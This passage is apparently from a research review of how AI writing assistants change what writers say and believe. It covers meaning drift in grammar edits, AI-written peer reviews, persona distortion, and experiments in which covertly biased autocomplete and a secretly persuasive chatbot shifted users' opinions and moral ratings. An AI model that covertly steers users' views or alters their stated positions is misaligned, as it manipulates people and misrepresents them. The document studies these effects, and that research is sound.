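where *P* is the average difference between two unaided works, *A* the difference between two AI-assisted ones, and *B* the difference between one of each. Take invented values of *P* = 0.6, *B* = 0.6 and *A* = 0.2. When half the people use the model, variety falls only from 0.6 to 0.5. When the other half join them, it falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

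If AI-assisted works differ from unaided ones more than unaided works differ from each other, the first users add variety. With *B* = 0.7 and a quarter of people using the model, the total rises slightly, to 0.61. This is a realistic possibility, because Jo and Raghavan found that the AI's first drafts formed a cluster separate from the human stories. The experiments on writing mostly compare groups in which nobody has the model with groups in which everybody does. A newspaper that receives a few AI-assisted letters a week may notice no loss of variety, but its editor can infer little from that about how varied the letters will be when nearly every reader uses the same assistant.

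## Text comparisons: whether the result still says what the writer meant

A newspaper editor who compares the week's letters can see how alike they are, but not whether each one says what its writer meant. The resident who asked a model to tighten her paragraph signed a weaker demand than she had written, and no one could tell that from the printed letter. The best way to detect such a change is to compare the text with one the same person wrote without the model. Texts by other people are less useful because their writers may have meant something else.

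### Essays on money and happiness

A three-part study released in March 2026 uses both kinds of comparison. In the first part, an experiment, 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote a short essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly chose who could consult an AI chatbot, and let those people use it however they liked. They later separated the people who had relied on it heavily to write the essay from those who had only asked it for information or advice.

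GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among the heavy users than among people without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in 100 essays written without AI had been neutral, about 51 in 100 essays by heavy users would have been.

The weakness is that participants were randomly given access to the chatbot but chose how heavily to use it. In an invented example, 40 of every 100 people have no firm view about money and write neutral essays with or without AI. Given a chatbot, 30 of these 40 use it to write their essays because they have little to say, compared with only 20 of the 60 people with a firm view. Of these 50 heavy users, 30 (60%) are neutral. Neutral essays are then 50% more common among heavy users than among people without AI, although the chatbot hasn't changed anyone's position. Only 10 of the 50 light users (20%)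 are neutral, so the two groups combined are still 40% neutral, which is why the safe comparison is between everyone who was offered the chatbot and everyone who wasn't.

The researchers infer that the AI-written essays fail to convey people's actual opinions. But they asked participants beforehand about AI and writing, not about money, so there is no record of their opinions to compare with the essays. One published conversation shows how hard it is to tell where a neutral position came from. The user asked the model for ideas, then told it to argue that people need some money for basic needs but that money alone can't bring true happiness. The model did so, but one of the ten ideas it had just offered was that money matters less once basic needs are met.

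The change in style is easier to see. The heavy users' essays had about half as many pronouns as the unaided ones and cited statistics and expert opinion more often. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who had written alone did, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays.

### Grammar corrections that change a claim

In the second part, the researchers decided what the models would do, so self-selection is not a problem. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each writer had revised a first draft after receiving comments from an expert. They gave those first drafts to three small models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from correcting the grammar to expanding the ideas.

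Measured with embeddings, the writers' own revisions moved the essays a short way in many directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, which for this topic was towards support for self-driving cars. In a general revision, the models' versions had 40–60% fewer pronouns and 57–90% more adjectives than the drafts, while the writers typically changed the frequency of any type of word by less than 5%.

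One student opened her essay with a car accident that had injured some of her roommate's friends. The table shows two of the essay's claims in different versions.

| Version | Claim about electric cars | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Student's draft | Self-driving cars would be electric and would save users money | Wary; would not buy one |
| Student's revision | Unchanged | Society should not popularise them |
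| GPT-5 mini, grammar only | If they are electric, they could lower costs | Wary; would not buy one |
| GPT-5 mini, general revision | Electric fleets could cut emissions and costs | Supports careful development; would not buy one now |

The student had written that self-driving cars "would be electric and would not require gasoline to operate". After the grammar edit, the sentence began "if self-driving cars are electric, they could reduce gasoline consumption". The new version is more defensible, since a self-driving car can run on gasoline, but it is no longer the student's claim. A teacher reading it would not see that the student had overlooked this possibility.

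The student's own revision changed the essay's argument more than the grammar edit did. It added a warning about lost jobs and turned a personal reluctance into a recommendation for society. A change of meaning isn't in itself a distortion, because people revise partly to find out what they think. This student chose the new position, but someone who asks for a grammar check hasn't asked for their argument to change.

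The study gives less evidence about light editing than its summary suggests. By one measure, GPT-5 mini's grammar edits moved the essays by about 0.05, while what the researchers call minimal edits moved them by at least 0.24. But the instruction for a minimal edit was to rewrite the essay at a similar length, which invites large changes. In some tests the models also received the expert's comments on the argument, which gave them some reason to change the content even when asked to correct the grammar. The example shows that a grammar edit can alter a claim, but most of the large shifts came from requests to rewrite.

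### Whether another model would notice

A writer might ask a second model to check that the first has preserved the meaning. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) tested this by changing one commitment in each of 80 passages, such as "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models judged whether the meaning had survived, first with only that change and then after another model had reworded everything around the altered sentence.

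The four models approved about 16% of the passages with a single change and 54% of the reworded ones. One approved a passage while describing the change as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift", so it had detected the difference but treated it as unimportant. With a short checklist covering certainty, frequency and scope, approvals of the reworded passages fell to about 6%.

Kaliutau planted these errors, so the percentages don't measure how often they occur in ordinary editing. The checklist may also make a model reject sound paraphrases. The only harmless changes in the test were to headings, and one of the four models rejected about a tenth of them when using the checklist. Still, writers most need a check when a text has been heavily rewritten, and the result suggests that asking a general question about whether the meaning is the same works poorly there.

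### AI-written peer reviews

The third part of the March study covers researchers who review one another's papers and have a professional reason to be careful. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, publishes its reviews. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) classified 15,899 of the reviews for the 2026 conference as entirely AI-written. Emi's company sells the detector, but when the company tested it on reviews from 2022, the detector classified no human reviews as fully AI-written.

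According to ICLR, reviewers could use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the content, though a review written entirely by a model could still breach the conference's code of ethics. This policy was looser than the ban on AI-written reviews that the March study describes.

The researchers chose about 9,000 papers that each had one human review and one AI review, so differences between papers can't explain the results. GPT-4o picked out the main strengths and weaknesses in each review. About 14% of the human reviews listed unclear writing as a weakness, compared with 6% of the AI reviews, possibly because a model can get through a badly written paper without the effort that makes a human reader complain. The AI reviews more often raised scalability (7% against 3%) and whether the results would hold elsewhere (18% against 11%).

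Scores averaged 4.43 in the AI reviews and 4.13 in the human reviews, on a scale from 0 to 10. The study's summary gives the difference as a full point, but it is 0.30.

Many reviewers who use a model probably choose the score themselves and leave the model to write the reasons. Emi argues that they are handing over the judgement as well, because AI reviews give higher scores than human ones and would give the same scores if the model were only wording the reviewers' opinions. But the gap at ICLR 2026 was only about a third of a point. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) had models review papers from that conference with nobody else involved. GPT-5 gave an average of 6.8, where human reviewers had given 4.3, and two other models gave 7.9. If reviewers had simply copied a model's score, the gap should have been closer to two and a half points. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*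 (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews. Fully generated reviews barely separated good papers from bad ones, and reviewers who used a model but stayed involved were much less lenient than those reviews.

If this is right, the text of a review can misrepresent the reviewer's opinion even when the score doesn't. An author might spend a month on scalability to answer an objection in the review that the reviewer never had.

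The scores in AI reviews were also less informative than those in human reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared both sets of scores with the final decisions on 8,015 papers that had human and AI reviews. When one accepted and one rejected paper were picked at random, the accepted paper had the higher human score about 82% of the time and the higher AI score about 71% of the time. Part of this gap may have arisen because ICLR had told the senior researchers who recommended decisions which reviews two detectors had flagged as AI-written.

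These comparisons can't show what the same reviewer would have written alone, and reviewers who have a language model write their review may be more lenient to begin with. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem with an experiment at ICML 2026, another large conference. It randomly assigned some papers and reviewers either to a ban on language models or to a policy that allowed them for help with understanding papers and polishing text. Average scores were almost identical (3.31 with the ban and 3.32 without, on a scale from 1 to 6), as were acceptance rates.

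This is reassuring about limited help but is weak evidence about reviews written entirely by a model. Many people ignored the rules, and a detector classed 48% of reviews from reviewers assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35% from the others. A gap like ICLR's would be about 0.15 on ICML's shorter scale. If only 13 in 100 reviews, the difference between the two groups, changed by that much, the average would move by 0.02, too little for the experiment to detect.

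### How readers picture the writer

In *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments in which 2,939 adults in Britain each wrote their opinions on political proposals, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination, with and without a model. Other people then read the texts without knowing who or what had written them. The team uses the term "persona distortion" for a systematic difference in how readers see the same person through the two texts.

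The main experiment took place in June and July 2025 with 1,501 of the writers. For each of three proposals, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a paragraph from only the rating, only the bullet points or only the writer's paragraph. The team asked writers to edit the result until it reflected their opinion.

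Writers changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and usually very little. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI's paragraph to their own, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. They had already written their own paragraph, so choosing the AI's saved them no work. But the text had no consequences for them, and people may read more carefully when their name will appear under it.

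A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs on 29 characteristics, and AI measurably changed the ratings on all of them. The main results leave out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own version, because those writers probably would never have sent the AI paragraph.

| Readers' impression | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Extreme in political opinion | +4.3 points |
| Confident | +7.4 points |
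| Informative | +22.7 points |
| Clear | +9.0 points |
| Optimistic | +9.5 points |
| Angry | −3.2 points |
| More educated | odds × 5.3 |
| Higher income | odds × 4.4 |
| Native English speaker | odds × 4.1 |

The points are on scales from 0 to 100. The last three rows need some explanation. If readers would place a writer above a certain level of education half the time, the odds are 1 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 5.3 raises the share to about 84%. Readers were also slightly more likely to think the writer was White.

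The less a model had to work from, the more it changed how the writer came across. Averaged over the 20 characteristics scored from 0 to 100, the change was 10.2 points when the model received only a rating and 9.8 when it received bullet points. Even when it received the writer's full paragraph, the change was 5.9 points when it was told to "improve" the text and 4.5 when it was told to "rewrite" it.

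Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of writers with the writers' own answers to the same questions, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. They needed this comparison because an impression can change without becoming false. Someone with a firm opinion and little practice at writing may sound hesitant on paper, and a model could make them sound as sure as they are.

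### Warnings, instructions and selection

The writers welcomed some of these changes. When asked whether they were okay with AI making their writing seem clearer, they gave an average rating of 80.8 on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was only 35.0 for making their politics seem more extreme, but they still accepted paragraphs that did both.

The team first tried warning people in an experiment with 669 new writers, some of whom had to acknowledge a pop-up message before editing and again before choosing a version. The message said that AI tends to make writing clearer, that it tends to make opinions seem more extreme, or both, depending on the group. None of the messages measurably changed how often people edited the text or preferred it.

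Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain the preference, but this conclusion is stronger than their test supports. Each group had fewer than 200 writers, so the experiment could have missed a change of several percentage points. A general warning also doesn't show writers what is wrong with the paragraph in front of them. Because they know what they meant, they have trouble seeing how a stranger will read it. A better test would show them how readers had rated that same text.

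The other remedies targeted the model. In an experiment with 769 writers, the model wrote all its paragraphs from bullet points, and without any remedy these paragraphs made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. With a 113-word instruction not to distort the writer's position, the increase was 6.2 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Selecting among several drafts worked better. The team used the ratings from the main experiment to train two reward models, which are models that predict a score. One predicted from a paragraph where readers would place its writer between 0 (strongly against) and 100 (strongly for). The other predicted from the bullet points where readers would have placed the writer's own paragraph. For each set of bullet points, the writing model produced ten drafts, and a program calculated how much stronger each one would seem than the writer's own text:

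δ = |draft − 50| − |own text − 50|

It then chose the draft with the smallest penalty. The penalty was 0.688 × δ for a draft that seemed too strong and 0.448 × |δ| for one that seemed too mild, because more writers had objected to appearing extreme than to appearing moderate.

Suppose the bullet points suggest that a writer's own paragraph would score 70, 20 points from the middle. A draft that scores 76 is 6 points too strong, for a penalty of 4.1. A draft that scores 62 is 8 points too mild, for a penalty of 3.6, so the program picks the milder draft although it is further from the target. The formula compares only strength, measured as distance from the middle, so a draft that scored 30 would have no penalty. The method therefore relies on the writing model to argue for the correct side.

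Selection reduced the distortion of stance from 7.4 points to 3.4, a 54.6% drop calculated from the unrounded figures. It also reduced the share of writers who preferred the paragraphs to their own, from 58.9% without a remedy to 48.8%.

### Why wanted and unwanted changes come together

The selected drafts also lost some of what writers liked. The boosts to perceived confidence and clarity each shrank by about 27%, and the boost to perceived knowledge shrank by about 17%. The program had not targeted any of these.

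Readers seem to infer several things from the same features of a text. Suppose the resident writes, "I suppose the library could open on Sundays, though I don't know what that would cost." A model might change this to "The library should open on Sundays," which is clearer and more confident but also a stronger demand. Restoring her doubt about the cost would represent her position more accurately but make the sentence less crisp.

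The ratings fit this account. Writers who seemed more extreme also tended to seem more confident (a correlation of 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match) and clearer (0.52). The more strongly a characteristic correlated with extremity, the more it shrank when the program selected for a faithful stance. Developers therefore have a commercial reason not to correct the distortion, because people choose between tools by how much they like the text.

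A good human editor can make a hesitant argument clear without making it sound more certain. The program could only choose from ten drafts by models that rarely express hesitancy clearly. A model trained to state uncertainty clearly might reduce the trade-off between clarity and hesitancy, but the team didn't test one.

### Trust and persuasion

Two further experiments, in June 2026, tested whether these impressions affect what readers do. In the first, 802 readers played a game with real money. For each paragraph, they had 20 pence and could send any part of it to the writer. They were told that the writer would receive three times what they sent and could return some of it. Readers sent 1.56 pence more to writers of AI-assisted paragraphs than to writers of unaided ones.

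In the other, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposal from 0 to 100 before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs moved their ratings 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's position.

Both effects were larger when the AI had changed the impression of the writer more. When the change was small, AI-assisted authors received 0.58 pence more and were not measurably more persuasive. When it was large, they received 2.49 pence more and were 2.87 points more persuasive.

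Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the effects come from distortion rather than from AI assistance in general. But they didn't randomise the amount of distortion. They picked the pairs of paragraphs whose earlier ratings differed most and least, and those ratings included clarity and informativeness. A pair can differ greatly because the AI exaggerated, or because the person's own paragraph gave few reasons and was hard to follow. Readers might trust and believe the better-written paragraph in either case. The experiments still show that readers respond to the difference, and that they credit the author with qualities the model supplied.

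### Neutral essays and extreme-seeming writers

The March study found that heavy users of AI wrote more neutral essays, while Röttger and colleagues found that AI made people seem more extreme. The findings may conflict less if the people who chose to use AI heavily would have written more neutral essays anyway. The model also had different information in the two experiments.

Röttger's models always received the writer's position in some form, but the chatbot in the essay experiment received only what the user chose to type. One heavy user asked it the essay question, then requested an "objective" opening followed by a more "subjective" paragraph, without ever giving a view. It makes sense for a model to present several positions when the writer hasn't given one, whereas a model that has the writer's position will usually argue for it and tends to leave out the writer's doubts.

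How people give their opinion also matters. The push towards extremity was strongest when the model worked from bullet points, although a bare rating caused slightly more distortion overall. A rating of 60 shows that the writer is only mildly in favour, whereas two bullet points give reasons for one side without showing how much weight they carry.

This doesn't explain everything, because the models that revised the essays on self-driving cars had the writer's whole argument and still made it more supportive of the cars. This shift makes a sceptic look more moderate and an enthusiast look more extreme, so averaging how extreme people seem could hide it.

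The topics and measures also differed. "It depends" is a reasonable answer to whether money leads to happiness, but a less natural one to a specific proposal about vaccination. GPT-4o sorted the essays into three categories, while human readers placed the political paragraphs on a scale. On that scale, a move from 65 to 70 counts as more extreme even though the paragraph still takes the same side.

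Adding one condition to Röttger's design would directly test whether missing information is the cause. Writers would still record their opinion first, but some of the models would then receive only the proposal. If the explanation is right, those paragraphs should be more neutral than the writers' opinions, and the ones written from bullet points should be more extreme. Until someone runs that test, a person who wants a model to represent a mild opinion would do well to say how mild it is and check that the draft keeps their doubts.

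## Experiments on whether writers change their minds

A model can make a writer's opinion look stronger than it is without changing it. Working with the model may also change the opinion itself, which is called an attitude shift. Such a shift can't be detected from the text alone, because the writer may not believe what it says.

### Is social media good for society?

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether a model's suggestions change writers' opinions, using 1,506 people in the United States. Each person earned $1.50 for replying to a post about whether social media is good for society, on a page that imitated Reddit. About a third wrote alone. The rest had inline suggestions from a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had secretly instructed to argue one side. For half of these writers it argued that social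 media is good, and for the other half that it is bad. Whenever a writer paused, a suggestion of a sentence or two appeared letter by letter, and the writer could accept it word by word.

When the instruction to favor one side appeared only at the start of the text, the model switched sides if a writer argued strongly for the opposite view. The program therefore repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With this change, 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended side.

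A separate group of 500 people judged the opinion in each sentence of the finished posts. People who wrote alone argued that social media is bad in 38% of their sentences and that it is good in 28%. Compared with them, writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

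Haste explains part of the assistants' effect on the posts. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), the assistants moved the posts by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but by only 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Still, participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and one in four accepted no suggestions.

After the task, a survey asked the writers whether social media is good for society. Of those who had written alone, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant, so most writers may well have answered as they would have anyway. The favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one moved them by 0.19 in the opposite direction. A general effect of using an assistant, such as a warmer feeling about technology, would instead have moved both groups the same way.

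Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask what each person had believed before the task, since people who have just stated a view may feel bound to defend it. The assistants had affected these recollections too, by 0.14 standard deviations, so some writers may have thought they had held their new opinion all along.

Few writers noticed that the assistant favored one side. Among those whose recalled opinion it supported, 10% disagreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those whose opinion it contradicted. About a third of the writers it supported and a fifth of those it contradicted thought it had influenced their argument.

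### Standardised tests, the death penalty and fracking

Four members of that team worked on a larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). It reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Both were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, and some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour the tests. Others read a list of the model's arguments first, then wrote without suggestions. The survey afterwards mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to disguise its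 purpose.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the autocomplete users ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than the people who wrote alone. The average would shift by about that much if half of them moved one step. The list of arguments had a weaker effect.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people answered a survey weeks before they wrote, so that changes in each person's opinion could be tracked. They wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions favoured the liberal side on some topics and the conservative side on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the model continued that the death penalty should be illegal because the Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. The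 opinions of people who wrote with the model again moved towards its side, while those of people who wrote alone did not.

About 30% of the autocomplete users in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested text. Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too, but Williams-Ceci told him only that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". That could be true of the average even if these participants didn't change their minds. For example, if the 70% who accepted something moved by 0.7 points and the rest didn't move, the average shift would still be 0.49. Whether they shifted matters because, if people who reject every suggestion are still influenced, being selective about suggestions gives little protection.

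As in 2023, most people missed the bias. About three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", Science News reports, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them.

### Why opinions might move

Suppose a resident with no firm view on Sunday library hours types "Opening the library on Sundays would" and the tool suggests "mean heating an empty building". She finishes her letter and then says in a survey that she opposes Sunday opening. She may have been persuaded by an argument she hadn't thought of, come to believe what she had just written, or taken the suggestion as a sign of what sensible people think.

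New arguments can shift opinions even when people write nothing. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search pages, some with an AI summary that favoured one side of a public debate. Those who saw a summary reported opinions closer to its position, and the effect was stronger when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle.

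Williams-Ceci's list of arguments worked less well than the autocomplete, which is the best evidence that something about writing with the tool adds to the effect, beyond the arguments themselves. The comparison isn't perfect, because the list presented its arguments all at once, before people had begun to think about their essays, while the autocomplete presented them one at a time, when the writer had paused and was probably looking for something to say. A closer control would show the same suggestions at the same moments but disable the key that accepts them.

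Jakesch and colleagues give two more reasons to doubt that new arguments are the whole explanation. The posts leaned towards the model's side from the first sentence, whereas persuasion should build up gradually, and most writers were unaware of any influence. Neither reason is strong, because the first suggestion could already contain a persuasive argument and people can easily forget where they got an idea.

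The idea that people come to believe what they write is much older than language models, and Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three versions of it. In cognitive dissonance, the resident feels uneasy about writing something she doesn't believe, so she changes her belief to match it. In self-perception, she has no settled view, so she works out what she thinks from what she wrote, as a stranger would. In biased scanning, she has spent several minutes thinking about heating bills and none on people with weekday jobs, so the bills come to mind first when she answers the survey.

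Biased scanning best fits a shift in opinion among people who accept no suggestions, because the resident can spend those minutes thinking about heating bills whether or not she uses the phrase. It also fits the interviews in *Reactive Writers*, whose participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but chose them from those the biased assistant offered. Dissonance is harder to reconcile with either finding, because it requires people to write something they don't believe.

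Jakesch and colleagues also found that the assistant most influenced writers who accepted many suggestions, and took this as support for the idea that writing affects opinion. However, people who already agree with an assistant accept more of its suggestions, so the pattern would appear even if accepting text had no effect on opinion.

There is some evidence against the idea that writers change their minds because they take the suggestion as a norm. In the 2023 experiment, the assistant looked like a typing aid rather than a person, and writers' comments showed no sense that they ought to go along with it, although most regarded it as knowledgeable even when it contradicted them. Deference should also weaken when people learn that the tool is biased, but Williams-Ceci's warnings made no measurable difference. That counts against conscious deference, at least among people who believed the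 warning.

None of these experiments was designed to separate the remaining explanations. Surveying people again later is one way to do it. If their opinions changed only because a thought was fresh in their minds, the change should fade within hours, but it could last if they had found a good argument or come to see their own position differently.

### Warnings and a chart of values

In Williams-Ceci's second experiment, some people received a warning before they wrote, and others learned about the bias immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. Science News compares the warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which would be easy to ignore, but Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, describes a more specific one. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," he says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, adding that the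 researchers also told participants about the bias. Röttger and colleagues tried pop-up messages about distortion, which also had no measurable effect.

The team had expected the warnings to work because similar ones help people resist misinformation. But a reader can set aside a false news story as a whole. A writer who is told that an assistant favours one side still has to decide what to do about each suggestion, and many of the suggestions are true. Williams-Ceci suggests that a warning may need to appear beside the suggestion itself.

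In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) had 149 people in India and the United States each write two short texts with suggestions from GPT-4o. The topics were ones Agarwal and colleagues had used, such as a favourite food or a request for leave. To show some participants what the AI "values", the researchers gave them a bar chart of GPT-4o's answers to 15 World Values Survey questions, including how important family, work and religion are in life.

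The model's words made up 24% of the texts by people who saw the chart at the start, and 36% of those by people who never saw it. The shares were 36% and 51% in India, and 11% and 22% in the United States. People who saw the chart at the start also gave more personal detail about their food, festivals and favourite celebrities. Requests for leave stayed vague whatever people had seen, with many citing a "family emergency".

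Two other groups answered the same 15 questions about themselves before seeing the chart, and one group saw their answers next to the model's. Neither group relied on the model significantly less than people without the chart, although Gao and colleagues had expected the side-by-side comparison to work best.

This failure casts doubt on the success, because the group that relied less on the model differed from the others in more than the chart. It was the only group that answered the questions about themselves after writing; everyone else, including the people without the chart, answered them before. Thinking about one's own values first may weaken the chart's effect, as the researchers suggest, or people who have just filled in a long questionnaire may be more willing to let the model write. The statistical test also treated each person's two texts as though different people had written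 them, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

The experiment measured how much people used the model, but not what they believed afterwards. If opinions can shift even among people who accept none of the model's suggestions, a chart that leads writers to accept fewer may protect their style more than their opinions.

### Biased AI and human judgement

In these experiments, the bias came from the researchers. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) examined how a machine can learn a small human bias, amplify it and pass it back to people.

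Researchers showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image classifier on these answers, and it labelled 65% of new sets as more sad. The classifier exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. When individual examples are hard to predict, a program can improve its score by guessing the more common answer more often.

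Another 50 people then judged 300 sets each. For every set they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's, and could change theirs. Before working with the classifier, they had called 49.9% of the sets more sad. In the last of six rounds, they called 61% more sad in their first answers. Since they gave those answers before seeing the classifier's, they had learned its bias and were no longer just copying individual answers.

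Glickman and Sharot repeated this step with answers from people instead of the classifier, and also with false labels.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Average rise in "more sad" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11% | 0.9 points (could be chance) |

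People gave way about as often to human answers labelled as AI as to real AI answers, so the label mostly explains why they gave way. This is better evidence for deference to AI than anything in the writing experiments. But relying on a machine is reasonable when judging faces that vanish after half a second, and people may feel less need for one when deciding whether the death penalty is wrong.

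The classifier produced no text or images, so it wasn't a generative model. A second task also used simple programs that weren't generative. In this task, people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. People who worked with a program that always overestimated began to overestimate too, while those who worked with a program that was always correct became more accurate. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more, although the two had influenced them equally.

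Only the third of the main tasks used a generative model, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When asked for photographs of a financial manager, it produced White men 85% of the time. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, looked at sets of the generated photographs for 1.5 seconds each, and then chose again. They picked White men 32% of the time before seeing the photographs and 38% after. People who looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

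These participants only looked at images and made nothing with the model. They also knew they were seeing AI pictures of financial managers, and were asked about financial managers right afterward, so some may have answered with the pictures in mind without changing their view of the profession. The researchers never trained a second system on the more biased answers. The experiments show that bias can pass from people to a machine and back, but the idea that it would keep growing with each round remains a prediction.

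### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Commercial writing assistants usually have no hidden instruction to argue one side. They might instead follow the writer's opinion, as GPT-3 did for Jakesch and colleagues when they did not constantly remind it which side to argue. Such an assistant could strengthen the opinions people already hold. Supporters and opponents would then move in opposite directions, leaving the average unchanged, and an experiment that compared only averages would miss the effect.

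Ordinary assistants also have leanings, as the revisions of student essays about self-driving cars showed, but these are weaker and less consistent than the ones researchers built in. But each writer in these experiments used the assistant once, for a few minutes, while many people use one every day. Repeated use could strengthen the effect, or people could learn to recognize a tool's leanings and discount them.

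The participants were also paid by the task and had little reason to care about the result. Someone writing to a newspaper under their own name would probably read the suggestions more critically. Jakesch and colleagues chose social media as a topic partly because few people have entrenched views on it. The second study reduces this concern because many Americans have firm opinions about the death penalty. It also repeats the main finding with newer models, but it isn't an independent replication because the teams overlap.

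Naaman told Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. The experiments measured answers on a scale soon after the task, not votes months later. They do support his own precaution of writing down his thoughts before he turns to AI for help, since the suggestions may work by directing what a writer thinks about.

### Values after a neutral conversation

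Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, removed the deliberate bias and used recent models. They had 200 American adults write advice on real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner prefers to stay. Everyone wrote about one dilemma alone, a second with AI and a third alone. For the second, 150 people discussed the dilemma with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash before writing their advice. The models were instructed to help people reason and never to recommend anything or promote any value. The other 50 people read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

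After each piece of advice, people read short descriptions of a person and rated how much each was like them, from 1 to 6. The researchers grouped the ratings into four kinds of value: openness to change (O), self-enhancement (E), which covers success and power, conservation (C), which covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence (T), which covers concern for others. They then calculated

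personal focus = (4 × O + 3 × E) / 7 − (C + T) / 2

The 4 and the 3 are the numbers of descriptions used to measure O and E. Someone who averages 4.5 on O, 3.5 on E, 4.2 on C and 4.8 on T scores 4.07 − 4.5 = −0.43, so they give slightly more weight to social values. The groups in the experiment started with scores between −0.29 and −0.47.

Talking to a model raised the score by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than reading the summary did, enough to bring a typical participant's score to about zero. The three models had similar effects. The score rose mostly because participants rated self-enhancement higher, and they did not report caring much less about others. Their rankings of the values didn't become measurably more alike, because participants moved in the same direction from different starting points.

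No one had chosen that direction, so a shift can happen without a biased instruction. What caused it is less clear. Each model gave very similar replies to different people, so if those replies emphasized what the person with the dilemma stood to gain, nearly everyone would have received that emphasis. But the conversations also took almost four minutes longer than reading the summary, and the extra time spent on the dilemma may have contributed.

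By the end of the third dilemma, the difference between people who had the conversation and people who read the summary was close to zero, and that part of the session took only about six minutes. Such a quick fade suggests that the conversation changed which values were on people's minds, not the values they live by. The effect could still matter to someone who makes a decision right after the conversation.

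### Moral judgements two weeks later

Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects on policy opinions, so their study can't show whether opinion changes during co-writing last. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did follow up with participants in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, but their chatbot was plainly meant to persuade, though not labeled that way, and participants didn't write anything with it.

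At the University of Hong Kong, 53 young adults used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings. The chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above the midpoint of 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. They discussed four other acts with a second chatbot, which kept the conversation away from morality.

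When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation, and was 6.8 two weeks later among the 47 people who returned. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later, but only 26 people had given any rating low enough to be included. Ratings of the other cases barely changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

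Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the change between the two later ratings was small enough to be due to chance. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more ordinary one the next time, with or without a conversation, and the chatbot always pushed in the direction of this drift. The other cases started near the middle on average, so their stability doesn't rule out drift as the explanation. The researchers report that further analyses did rule it out. Randomly assigning the chatbot's direction in every case would have avoided the problem.

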